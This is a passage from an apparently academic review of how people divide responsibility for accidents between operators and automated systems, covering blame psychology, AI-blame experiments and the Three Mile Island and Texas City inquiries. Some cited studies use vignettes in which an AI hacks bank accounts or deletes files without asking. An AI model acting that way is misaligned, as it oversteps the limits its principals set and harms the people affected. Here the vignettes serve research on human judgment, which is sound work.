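Four of the five employees gave the operator full responsibility for the 10,000-shekel loss, as a but-for test would. Their colleague in the control room gave a low rating, in line with the information share. Consistent with this, the managers talked about what would have happened if the operator had called the supervisor, while the control-room operator talked about how reliable the alerts were. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, writes that pivotality matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. So perceived and calculated responsibility differ partly because they address different causal questions, and a manager could accept the entire ResQu calculation and still give the operator full responsibility.

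But-for causation can't be the whole explanation. The button press was also a but-for cause of the 2,000-shekel loss, yet three employees lowered their ratings for it. The decision to inspect was a but-for cause of the delay, but the quality assurance manager gave the operator little responsibility for that. A but-for test also gives no reason to single out the operator, since the false alert was equally a but-for cause, though the questionnaire didn't ask about the sensor. People may also prefer unusual events to normal ones when they name causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causality that takes this into account. By that standard, the short circuit should have attracted more attention than a button that operators press 144 times a day.

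### Choosing a question for discipline, design and compensation

Discipline should depend on the choice the operator made with the information available, or with information that a rule known in advance required the operator to get. The most useful figure for this is the difference in expected loss between the chosen action and the best one. It is zero for an operator who obeyed an ordinary alert and 143 NIS for one who ignored the three clues, even if both lost 10,000 NIS of milk. The information share is a poor basis for discipline because an operator can supply most of the information and decide well, as in Douer and Meyer's example, or supply little and still overlook a good reason to check.

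Designers need to know which change would prevent the most losses for its cost, regardless of who is to blame. Rausand lists deciding where to improve a system as one of the main uses of importance measures. In the small tree, perfect checking by the operator and a sensor that never gave false alerts would each prevent 83% of incidents, but the operator's checks would cost millions of shekels a month. Adding an interlock with a separate level gauge that failed one time in 100 would reduce incidents by about 82%. It would also cut the operator's Fussell–Vesely importance from 83% to about 5%, and the leaking valve would become the main problem.

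Compensation requires identifying a cause and deciding how to divide the damages. The dairy doesn't fine its operators for a wrong wash, so a realistic dispute would be between the dairy and a supplier. Suppose detergent gets into some milk and nobody can establish whether a false alert or a leaking valve was the cause. In the small tree, the probability of a false alert is 83%. Under the general civil rule that Douer and Meyer describe, a court treats the more probable explanation as certain, so the valve's maker would pay nothing. If a court instead divided damages by probability, the valve's maker would pay 17% of them.

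When investigators know that several failures combined, they need shares of responsibility that add up to 100%, which neither the but-for test nor pivotality provides. One method is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide responsibility among agents who could have prevented an outcome, and gives more to those who had a better chance of stopping it. The false alert and the button press would each get 50%, since the loss needed both. If the investigator adds the decision to fit only one sensor, each share falls to a third. Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to the work. At the dairy, the operator's share would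 also depend on how many other causes the investigator listed.

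## Why operators and observers judge the same act differently

People disagree about the dairy operator partly because they ask different causal questions. But operators and managers can also disagree when they ask the same question. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this, most of which imply that someone is mistaken. A rival view is that observers apply a different standard and may not be mistaken.

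### Overlooking the situation

Observers who make the fundamental attribution error explain an act by the person's character and give too little weight to the circumstances. A textbook from Lumen Learning describes a demonstration in which a quizmaster asked a contestant five questions, and the contestant could answer only one. The quizmaster had written the questions from his own obscure knowledge, so he already knew the answers. Student observers still rated him significantly more intelligent than the contestant.

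An accident investigator has an advantage similar to Joe's, because he or she already knows that the sensor had shorted. If observers make this error in a plant, they will call an operator careless for obeying a false alert, and learning that 3,999 of every 4,000 alerts are true will barely change their judgment. The observers in Douer and Meyer's paired experiment did distinguish less between the good and the poor aid than the actors did, though they may just have been describing the actors' behavior.

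The actor–observer difference is the related idea that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. Textbooks treated it as well established until 2006, when the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 published studies and found an average effect close to zero. After he corrected for possible publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the average was zero.

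However, the average combines opposite results. Malle found the predicted difference for negative events and the reverse for positive ones. This fits the paired experiment, in which actors and observers gave similar ratings overall after 100 mostly correct decisions. Plants usually hold reviews after something has gone wrong, which is when a difference is most likely. An operator who catches a fault should be more likely than colleagues to attribute the catch to skill. Because the difference reverses when the event flatters the actor, it looks more like self-protection than a difference in viewpoint.

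### Explanations that protect the person who gives them

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 1966 experiment in which Elaine Walster's subjects held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Walster suggested that people want to believe they can control such events. Kelly Shaver failed to reproduce her result in 1970, and proposed that the judgment depends on whether the person making it can imagine being in the same accident. This idea became the theory of defensive attribution, which holds that people explain accidents in ways that protect themselves or their group.

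*Defensive attribution hypothesis and serious occupational accidents* (1992) tested the theory on 99 serious industrial accidents in southern Finland, using interviews with 73 victims, 65 co-workers and 71 foremen. The victims tended to cite external causes, while the co-workers and foremen tended to cite the victim's actions.

Kouabenan, in *Rôle des croyances dans le management de la sécurité* (the role of beliefs in safety management), summarises his own research in construction, chemicals, energy and other industries. People high in an organisation attribute accidents to workers' inattention, inexperience and disregard for safety measures, while people at the bottom cite time pressure, poor equipment, managers who put output first, and bad luck. This bias grows with the severity of the accident, especially if the person explaining it could end up in the same situation. It can also depend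 on whether the report goes to the safety department, the labour inspectorate or an insurer.

Kouabenan adds that people tend to believe sophisticated installations are reliable or even infallible, because they have only a vague idea of how these work. In an automated plant, that belief would make negligence seem the obvious explanation for any accident.

The most detailed figures come from Gyekye, in *Causal Attributions for Industrial Accidents*, who compared 320 people from mines and factories in Ghana with 209 from factories in Finland. All of them had been the victim of a serious accident, a co-worker who witnessed one, or the victim's supervisor. They answered yes or no to questions about it:

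| Percentage answering yes | Ghana: victims | Ghana: co-workers | Ghana: supervisors | Finland: victims | Finland: co-workers | Finland: supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim followed the company's safety policy | 97% | 83% | 42% | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Hazard was perceptible as it developed | 37% | 39% | 74% | 24% | 32% | 37% |
| Victim could have done things another way | 41% | 36% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
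| Similar accidents had happened before | 65% | 60% | 63% | 22% | 23% | 23% |

Within each country, the three groups agreed almost exactly about earlier accidents but disagreed much more about whether the victim had followed the rules. If each Ghanaian supervisor was describing an accident to one of the 121 victims, the two must have contradicted each other about the safety policy in more than half of the cases. Victims and supervisors were only about 10 points apart in either country on whether the victim could have acted differently, a gap that could be due to chance in samples of this size.

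These answers fit defensive attribution, but they don't show which group was distorting the facts. Gyekye suspects the victims, partly because earlier research attributes 80–85% of accidents to human error. Those percentages usually come from observers' analyses of the accidents, so they can't show that observers are right. Supervisors also have a motive to distort the facts, since an accident caused by broken rules reflects less badly on them than one caused by bad equipment.

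Gyekye also concludes that Ghanaian workers prefer external explanations because their culture is more collectivist. But all the Ghanaian groups, including supervisors, reported earlier accidents of the same kind nearly three times as often as the Finns, and it is reasonable to blame a machine that keeps hurting people. The measurements were also rough. The scales for internal and external causes had reliability coefficients of only 0.45 and 0.51, where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The supervisors filled in the questionnaire themselves, while interviewers questioned the workers, sometimes through an interpreter.

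The Finnish group has exactly as many victims, co-workers and supervisors as the 1992 study, so the two almost certainly describe the same people. The field evidence therefore comes from fewer independent samples than there are papers. *Causal attributions of Ghanaian industrial workers for accident occurrence* (Gyekye, 2004) also reported that victims gave more external explanations than supervisors did.

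Co-workers provide a better test of motive, because they saw the accident but were not hurt. Of the 117 co-workers in Ghana, those who identified with the victim or the victim's situation held the victim less responsible than the 40 who did not. Shaver's version of the theory predicts this. But people who do similar work also know more about its pressures, and that knowledge could explain their leniency. Either motive or knowledge may likewise explain why the dairy's control-room operator defended the operator in all three stories.

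Defensive attribution is hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which explanation will protect whom. In *A Study on Gravity Perception, Causal Attributions and Risk Perception*, 38 manual technical workers attributed colleagues' accidents mainly to bad luck or to the victim's errors. Either explanation can be comforting, because bad luck is nobody's fault and a worker who blames an error can resolve not to make it.

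Attitudes to incident reviews may matter as much as rank. *How perceptions of experience-based analysis influence explanations of work accidents* is the closest of these studies to automated control, because its 2013 survey covered managers and workers in the chemical (409 people) and nuclear (222) industries. The more effective they thought their organisation's analysis of past incidents was, and the more involved in it they felt, the more they explained accidents by factors internal to the workers. Perhaps workers who trust the process feel less need to defend themselves. But people could also learn to look for worker error if reviewers keep finding it, and an internal explanation isn't necessarily correct.

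*The influence of managerial safety practices and defensive communication climate*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, links workers' explanations to how defensively people in the organisation communicate, but reports no direct link to managers' safety practices. If defensive attribution occurs in a plant, operators and managers should disagree most after serious losses and when the report could lead to punishment.

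### Knowing how it ended

Everyone in these field studies knew that an accident had happened, so that knowledge alone can't explain why supervisors judged more harshly than victims did. It could still have made everyone judge more harshly than they would have before the accident.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked in advance. In Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 experiment, which Baron and Hershey describe, subjects read a scenario, learned how it ended, and estimated how probable people who didn't know the ending would consider that outcome. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave.

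At the dairy, an operator who doubted an alert faced a 1 in 445 chance that the container still held milk. Inspecting is the better choice only when that chance exceeds about 13%, so a manager judging in hindsight would have to overestimate it nearly 60-fold before pressing the button looked like a mistake. But a manager who never calculates the probability may simply feel that the operator should have known.

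Outcome bias can occur even when the probability of a bad outcome isn't in dispute. Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates all the relevant information the decision maker had, along with the result. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. When the patient himself made the decision, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75.

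Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. The students rated the successful case higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would have reduced the effect.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided that problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when it succeeded than when it failed, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than one who read about a failure roughly 71–78% of the time. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard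 deviations. Incident reviewers are in much the same position as these participants, since they also see only one outcome.

It is sometimes reasonable to take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey point out that it can be evidence of what the decision maker knew, if the judge doesn't know that already. The dairy calculation assumes that an operator doubts 10% of true alerts and 90% of false ones. A manager who learns only that an alert was false should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the operator doubted it from about 10% to 90%. The manager would be wrong to conclude that the operator should have acted on that doubt, because obeying the alert was the better choice even for an operator who doubted it.

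The wording of the question matters too. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the decision because "responsibility" can also mean how much punishment someone deserves, and they accept that people may reasonably punish worse consequences more severely. Aiyer and colleagues found that the outcome also affected ratings of responsibility. The dairy's employees rated responsibility, so their greater leniency after the smaller loss doesn't establish outcome bias.

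### Judging the operator's duty

Malle and colleagues also proposed a path model of blame, in which people reach a judgement in steps. They ask whether someone caused the harm and whether it was intentional. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. They assign more blame to someone who had both than to someone who lacked either.

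Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the model on 199 American mock jurors. The jurors read stories about harm involving AI, answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligations and capacity, and then divided the fault. The researchers conclude that the model's factors reliably predict how the parties' shares of fault compare. The test favoured the model somewhat, because the researchers also used these questions as an attention check, with answers fixed in advance, and excluded anyone who failed it for both stories.

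The dairy managers' answers follow these steps fairly well. The operator caused the loss by accident, had the job of starting washes correctly and, in the managers' view, could have called the supervisor. Their answers differ from the calculation mainly over capacity, which can mean the ability to check any container or the ability to tell which of 4,000 alerts was false. The operator had only the first ability, so a manager can reasonably assign full responsibility only if they have that meaning in mind.

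Observers can blame people who had an obligation even if they did not cause the outcome. In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris investigated whether observers blame leaders they know did not cause the accident. They explain such blame by "proxy logic", in which the leader stands in for the organisation, and associate it with cultures that focus on the causal influence of groups. Because this kind of blame does not depend on the person's causal role, it is consistent with a calculated responsibility share of zero.

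But people don't always apply the capacity condition, even when they recognise that it matters. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer.

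Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and recognised that this made the crash harder to avoid. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They may have reasoned that a distracted driver is at fault for losing the ability to respond. That reasoning fits a driver who decides to read the news better than one whose mind wanders, but participants blamed the two about equally. In a plant, managers might likewise blame an operator for a slow response after hours of uneventful monitoring, even while accepting that such monitoring dulls anyone's attention.

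### Telling a bias from a different standard

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one detail of an incident at a time and giving each version to different people:

| What changes | What stays the same | Result that suggests bias | Result that suggests a different standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the container held milk | Everything the operator knew | People rate the decision lower after a loss | People rate the decision the same |
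| Whether plant rules require a call to the supervisor | The alert and the loss | Blame hardly changes | Blame rises when a rule requires the call |
| Whether anyone could have answered the call | The rule and the loss | Blame hardly changes | Blame falls when nobody could answer |
| Whether the rater could face blame for a similar loss | The whole story | Raters who could face blame are more lenient | Ratings stay the same |

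To test the effect of the outcome fairly, the researchers would have to tell raters everything relevant that the operator knew, including how often alerts are false. Otherwise raters could reasonably take a loss as evidence that the operator had some warning. The researchers would also have to ask separately about the quality of the decision and responsibility for the loss. To compare raters in different roles, they would need to assign the roles at random, because real managers and operators differ in training and experience as well as in what they stand to lose.

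An investigator can't rerun an incident with a different outcome, but can ask operators and observers the same factual questions before asking about blame. If they agree on what the rules required and what the operator could have known, but still disagree about responsibility, they are probably applying different standards. In Gyekye's Ghanaian study, accident victims and supervisors already disagreed on a factual question, whether the victim had followed the safety policy. Different standards could explain that disagreement only if supervisors took "policy" to mean the written rules and victims took it to mean customary practice. Asking each of them to name the rule would have shown whether they did.

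## When people hold the machine responsible

The dairy's employees rated only the operator, so nobody knows how responsible they would have considered the shorted sensor. Other researchers have asked people directly about the machine, usually a robot or an AI system and occasionally something closer to an alert. The answers depend on how autonomous the machine seems, whether it did something wrong, and which people the questionnaire lists alongside it.

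### Autonomy, or the name of it

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan of North Carolina State University gave 164 people stories in which a human and a robot failed at a workplace task. According to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved in workplace safety*, each story emphasised the role of the worker, the robot or the surroundings, and participants then allocated blame among the three. The study's abstract, which Inverse reprints, reports that participants generally blamed humans most, then robots, then the surroundings. They blamed autonomous robots almost as much as the humans, but non-autonomous robots almost as little as the surroundings.

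In its press release, NC State put this more strongly than the abstract does, saying that participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous and the human only monitored it. Gillan also asked whether employers would want robots that can take the blame for errors, since that might make it harder to hold employees accountable.

A robot that works alone contributes more than one that a worker steers, so these participants may just have been judging the robot's role. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) changed only what the machine was called. In one of their 24 accidents, a metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker who is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was. Across all the accidents, the 145 participants blamed robots more than machines,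 but only by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale.

People thought the robots were better able to control themselves and influence events, and this perceived agency accounted for about half of that difference. Dawtry and Callan argue that agency matters because something that can choose could have behaved differently. However, a machine with the same program and inputs would normally do the same thing again, whatever its label. The label changes people's beliefs about the machine, but it would not change the dairy operator's calculated share.

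### Warnings with and without AI

The experiment closest to a plant alert involves cars. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) describes a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches from the right. An AI assistant is either off or advises the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately on a 200-point scale.

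When judging a crash, participants held the assistant 47 points more responsible if it was active than if it was inactive, and held the driver 28 points less responsible. They still held the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants also largely agreed that the assistant was a tool, which is odd, since people don't usually hold tools responsible.

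In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system had no AI, and its responsibility rating was no higher when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a warning system only when it uses AI. The evidence for this is good for the machine's rating but weaker for the driver's. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was active, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29. The interval for the fall with AI was 17 to 38, so the two falls could be the same size. Perhaps any warning makes people hold the driver slightly less responsible.

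Participants also held the active AI 86 points more responsible when the driver avoided a crash than when the cars collided, while the driver's rating hardly changed. If plant staff judged alarms this way, they would give the alarm system some of the credit for faults that operators caught, but put most of the blame for missed faults on the operators.

### Working beside a real robot

*Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gorny and Schäfer, 2025) reports an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in which participants, unlike readers of a story, had something at stake. They worked for pay on a realistic production line, some alongside a physical industrial robot.

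The two-station line made a motor component. The first worker was always human and the second was either a human or a KUKA robot, as Gorny and Schäfer explain in *Adaptive Design in Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier account of the experiment. The first worker could pass each half-finished part to the second station or put it in a waiting queue, which completed it after a certain time. The team earned €0.60 for every finished component, whichever route it took.

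Workers passed fewer parts to the robot than to a human coworker, although overall productivity was the same. Afterwards, in a task with money at stake, they assigned more responsibility to robots than to human coworkers.

Gorny and Schäfer also tested whether a sense of control would soften these reactions, since people tend to dislike algorithms they can't influence. In the adaptive version, the robot ran faster when the first worker was faster. When the coworker was human, the first worker's speed affected the coworker's feedback or piece rate instead. According to the earlier account, adaptivity slightly increased the proportion of parts that workers passed on. It also reduced the blame on the second station, but this reduction could be due to chance and was not specific to robots. The 2025 paper describes the effects of adaptivity as marginal. The experiment therefore gives little reason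 to think a more responsive machine would attract less blame, but it is a fairly indirect test, because a robot can respond to people without making them feel in control.

Workers may have given robots higher responsibility ratings because they thought worse of the robot or, as Gorny and Schäfer suggest is possible, because they were reluctant to blame a fellow participant. Either explanation would produce the same ratings.

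An experiment in which people carried a box together offers some support for reluctance. In *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023) used pairs of students as a stand-in for future human–robot teams, so no robot took part. Each pair lifted a box of bricks with a cup of water on top, trying to be quick without spilling any. For some pairs, a warning tone interrupted two of the four trials, and both partners had to hold still until it stopped. The researchers then told every pair that it had failed to win the prize.

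Without the tone, participants blamed themselves more, though the researchers had expected them to blame their partners. With the tone, they spread the blame about evenly, giving themselves 2.9 on a seven-point scale, their partner 2.8 and the tone 3.1. Their trust in their partner also rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but showed no clear change in pairs that never heard the tone.

Hsiung and colleagues report that blame of the partner was one point higher with the tone than without it. But the averages they give for the two questions behind this score imply scores of 2.2 without the tone and 2.5 with it, so the increase may be much smaller. Either way, the tone didn't reduce blame of the partner. Participants who blamed the tone more tended to blame their partner more, with a correlation of 0.85.

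### Who did something wrong

Studies of AI seem to disagree about whether people blame the human or the machine more, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in which one broke a rule.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and to a similar extent whether it was the human or the machine.

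*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* fits this pattern. In its stories, an AI system makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who had chosen what, and participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100:

| Who chose the goal and the method | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 82 | 62 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
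| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

People judged the AI to be the main cause once it chose the illegal method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, so people weren't simply blaming it in proportion to its autonomy. When the roles were reversed, and an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack, the person scored over 90 and the AI under 30.

In the top row, where both parties did something wrong, people considered the human more of a cause. In a survey of almost 5,000 people about cars that a human and a machine drive together, respondents also blamed the human more when both drivers made mistakes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

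People also tend to hold the human more responsible when nobody knows who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people, who read that a bank worker and a teammate, either an AI system or another employee, had mishandled loan applications. Participants assigned the worker 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the worker. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for about 44% of the effect. People saw the AI as carrying out a restricted role and the human as free to question it.

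This is a comparison with a human teammate, so it doesn't mean the worker always got most of the responsibility. In one study, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 48 points out of 100 and the AI 52.

Nyilasy and colleagues also asked the same question about oneself and about another person after a bad outcome, which the student inspection experiments did not do. Participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than observers gave a worker in the same position. This fits Malle's finding that actors and observers differ over negative events, though the actors in this study had only imagined the job.

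Tentatively, people may hold responsible whoever broke a norm, and lean towards the human if both did or if they can't tell. This rule would not explain the Karlsruhe result, where the robot had done nothing wrong. If the rule holds in plants, whether colleagues hold an operator responsible depends on whether they see a false alert as the machine's error. The dairy managers who cited the failure to consult had identified a norm that the operator broke.

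### Does blaming the machine relieve the person?

In their last study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one party reduced blame on the other. Nyilasy and colleagues couldn't test this because they used a slider on which every point given to the AI was a point taken from the worker. Rating each party separately makes the test possible, and the results are mixed.

Participants did blame the driver in Longin and colleagues' study somewhat less, but those in Dawtry and Callan's study blamed safety managers equally whether a "robot" or a "machine" had caused the injury. In another of their experiments, a military robot killed a civilian girl. Making the robot more sophisticated raised its blame from 2.9 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but had no detectable effect on the blame for the officer who ordered its use (5.0) or for its operator (4.7 to 4.9). One explanation is that these people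 had a duty to keep the machine safe, however sophisticated it was. Plant operators usually have such a duty too.

Removing human control doesn't necessarily increase blame on the machine either. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an experiment in which 260 people read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, and the patient died. In one version a nurse had to approve each decision, in another the nurse could step in when necessary, and in a third the nurse had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the AI's responsibility practically the same in all three. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board changed considerably when the nurse had no control, but hardly differed between the other two versions. The difference between approving decisions and being able to step in doesn't matter in the ResQu model either.

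In practice, people often lose the option of blaming the machine, because an employer can't discipline a controller. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. In this analysis, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked for a new division.

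Three jurors had started with identical figures for a leaked manuscript, including 15% for the AI:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its fault to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this was proportional, as with the juror who raised everyone's share by the same factor. In 27% of cases, they gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share. An incident form with no space for the equipment might shift blame towards the operator in the same way.

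### What "the controller" can mean

When people hold a robot responsible, they may have the object in mind or somebody behind it. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase. The owner may have used it in a room it wasn't built for, the manufacturer may have left out a way of detecting vases, or the fault may lie with whoever supplied a module or put the modules together. At the dairy, "the controller was to blame" could mean any of these things:

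| Meaning | What would have to be true | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed | An electrical short disabled the sensor | Nobody in the control room |
| The supplier sold a poor device | The sensor shorts too easily | The supplier |
| The programming was poor | The software could have checked the reading against other data | Whoever specified or wrote it |
| Maintenance was poor | An inspection would have found the fault | Maintenance staff, or whoever set their schedule |
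| The plant relied on one sensor | An independent gauge would have caught the error | The engineers and managers who approved the design |

Only the short circuit and the reliance on one sensor are known about the dairy. A rating of "the controller" can't provide the evidence needed for the other rows.

Questionnaires rarely make these distinctions because most of the researchers want to know whether people treat a machine as an agent. Listing suppliers and technicians would complicate that question, and the short stories in the questionnaires seldom say what each of those people did. Even "blame" can combine different judgments. Dawtry and Callan averaged agreement that the robot caused the accident with agreement that it was morally responsible, so someone who meant only that the rod came from the robot would have raised the robot's score.

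In their comments, Nguyen and colleagues' jurors interpreted the machine's share of the blame very differently. One blamed an AI for deleting files without asking anyone and saw no separate fault in the company. Another assigned the AI less fault, reasoning that the company should have taught it not to reveal confidential information.

Adding parties to the list can change the ratings of those already on it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a software tool, which carried it out. When the AI chose the method, the split lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing and participants rated each party separately. The split made little difference when the user had ordered the hack. Adding the developer also lowered the user's rating but barely affected the AI's. An operator's rating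 may therefore depend on whether the form lists "the control system" or names the sensor and the software separately.

A more detailed list of parties can also reveal who people hold responsible for a bad design. In a further experiment with 520 people, *In the loop, out of sync* compared hospital systems that met two conditions with systems that didn't. The system had to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities and limits. When systems failed these conditions, blame shifted towards the IT staff and the board, with no detectable change in blame for the AI or the nurse. A questionnaire that asked only about the nurse and the AI would have missed this effect.

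### From robots to alerts and control loops

A dairy alert is much less like an agent than most of the machines in these studies because it leaves the action to the operator, so the North Carolina results suggest that people would blame it little. The car experiment also suggests this, since people held an ordinary warning system no more responsible when it was active. But the dairy's false alert prompted the loss, whereas the car's warning was meant to prevent a crash, so people might well judge the dairy alert more harshly.

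If this prediction is right, perceived and calculated responsibility diverge at alerts because people focus on who acts, while the ResQu calculation depends on whose information determines the action. In the dairy, the operator acts, but the sensor supplies nearly all the information. (The machine's calculated share is still not whatever remains after subtracting the operator's.) A supplier could probably increase the blame people place on the alert by advertising it as AI, without changing its accuracy.

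Control loops are a harder case. A loop that adjusts the steam to a pasteuriser makes each change without human approval, so it is autonomous in the North Carolina sense. But people chose both its goal and its method, as in the stories where the user told the AI to hack. Participants held that user more responsible than the AI. In a plant, the person giving the instructions might be the engineer who programmed the loop or the manager who approved the set point. The operator on shift may have done neither, but is the person colleagues can see.

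Plant staff also know things that readers of a short story don't, such as how often a particular sensor fails and who last repaired it. That knowledge could help them blame the equipment more accurately, or it could lead them to blame a troublesome device for faults it didn't cause. The Karlsruhe participants came closest to real plant work, but they judged a robot that moved parts beside them, so their ratings are a better guide to how people judge robot coworkers than to how they judge a light on a control panel.

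## How accident inquiries divide responsibility between operators and control systems

Study participants who read a short account of an accident have only the facts the researchers give them, while official investigators can test the instruments, recover the control system's records and interview the crew. The investigators' final conclusions often differ from what a company or regulator said in the first months after the accident.

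Douer and Meyer took the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human is blamed despite having had only limited control over it, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it but harms the operator. To test her claim on real accidents, we need to know who was blamed and how much those people could see and do.

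### Three Mile Island: the relief-valve light

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The main inquiry was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a twelve-member body chaired by John Kemeny.

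The commission found that the control room's indicator light for the valve showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were used to keeping the water in the pressuriser, one part of the system, at a specified level, and they worried about filling the system completely. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. This left much of the reactor core without water and severely damaged it. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived despite the stuck valve.

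The operators' own contribution was large here, because replacing them with a wire that kept the pumps running would have saved the reactor. In the dairy, a wire would have made the same mistake as the operator.

The operators made their decision with poor information. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the system could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The displays gave the pressure and temperature but did not directly show that the combination meant the water was turning to steam. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve, but the emergency procedure did not state that the leak would continue until they did. Even so, the commission found that they had failed to heed other signs of the open valve.

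Time's *Human error is to blame* took its headline from an inquiry by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that had licensed the plant. In its film for visitors, the plant's owner was less severe and blamed a mixture of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures.

The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but said that this did "not speak to the fundamental causes". Its best evidence was a 1977 incident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the same kind of valve had stuck open and the operators had also wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island thirteen months later. If two crews at different plants make the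 same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as their training or the design of the reactor, than carelessness in one of them.

The final report still calls inappropriate operator action "the major factor" that turned an incident into a serious accident. It traces that action to poor training, confusing procedures, a failure to learn from past incidents and a badly designed control room, and attributes these to the plant's owner, its suppliers and the NRC. The commission also concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". A 1974 government study had already estimated probabilities high enough to predict one within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run, although hindsight may have made the inevitability seem more obvious than it was.

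### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it was shut. The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

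The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated for two years. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares what the board operator, who ran the unit from a control screen, could see with the level that investigators later calculated:

| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
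| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

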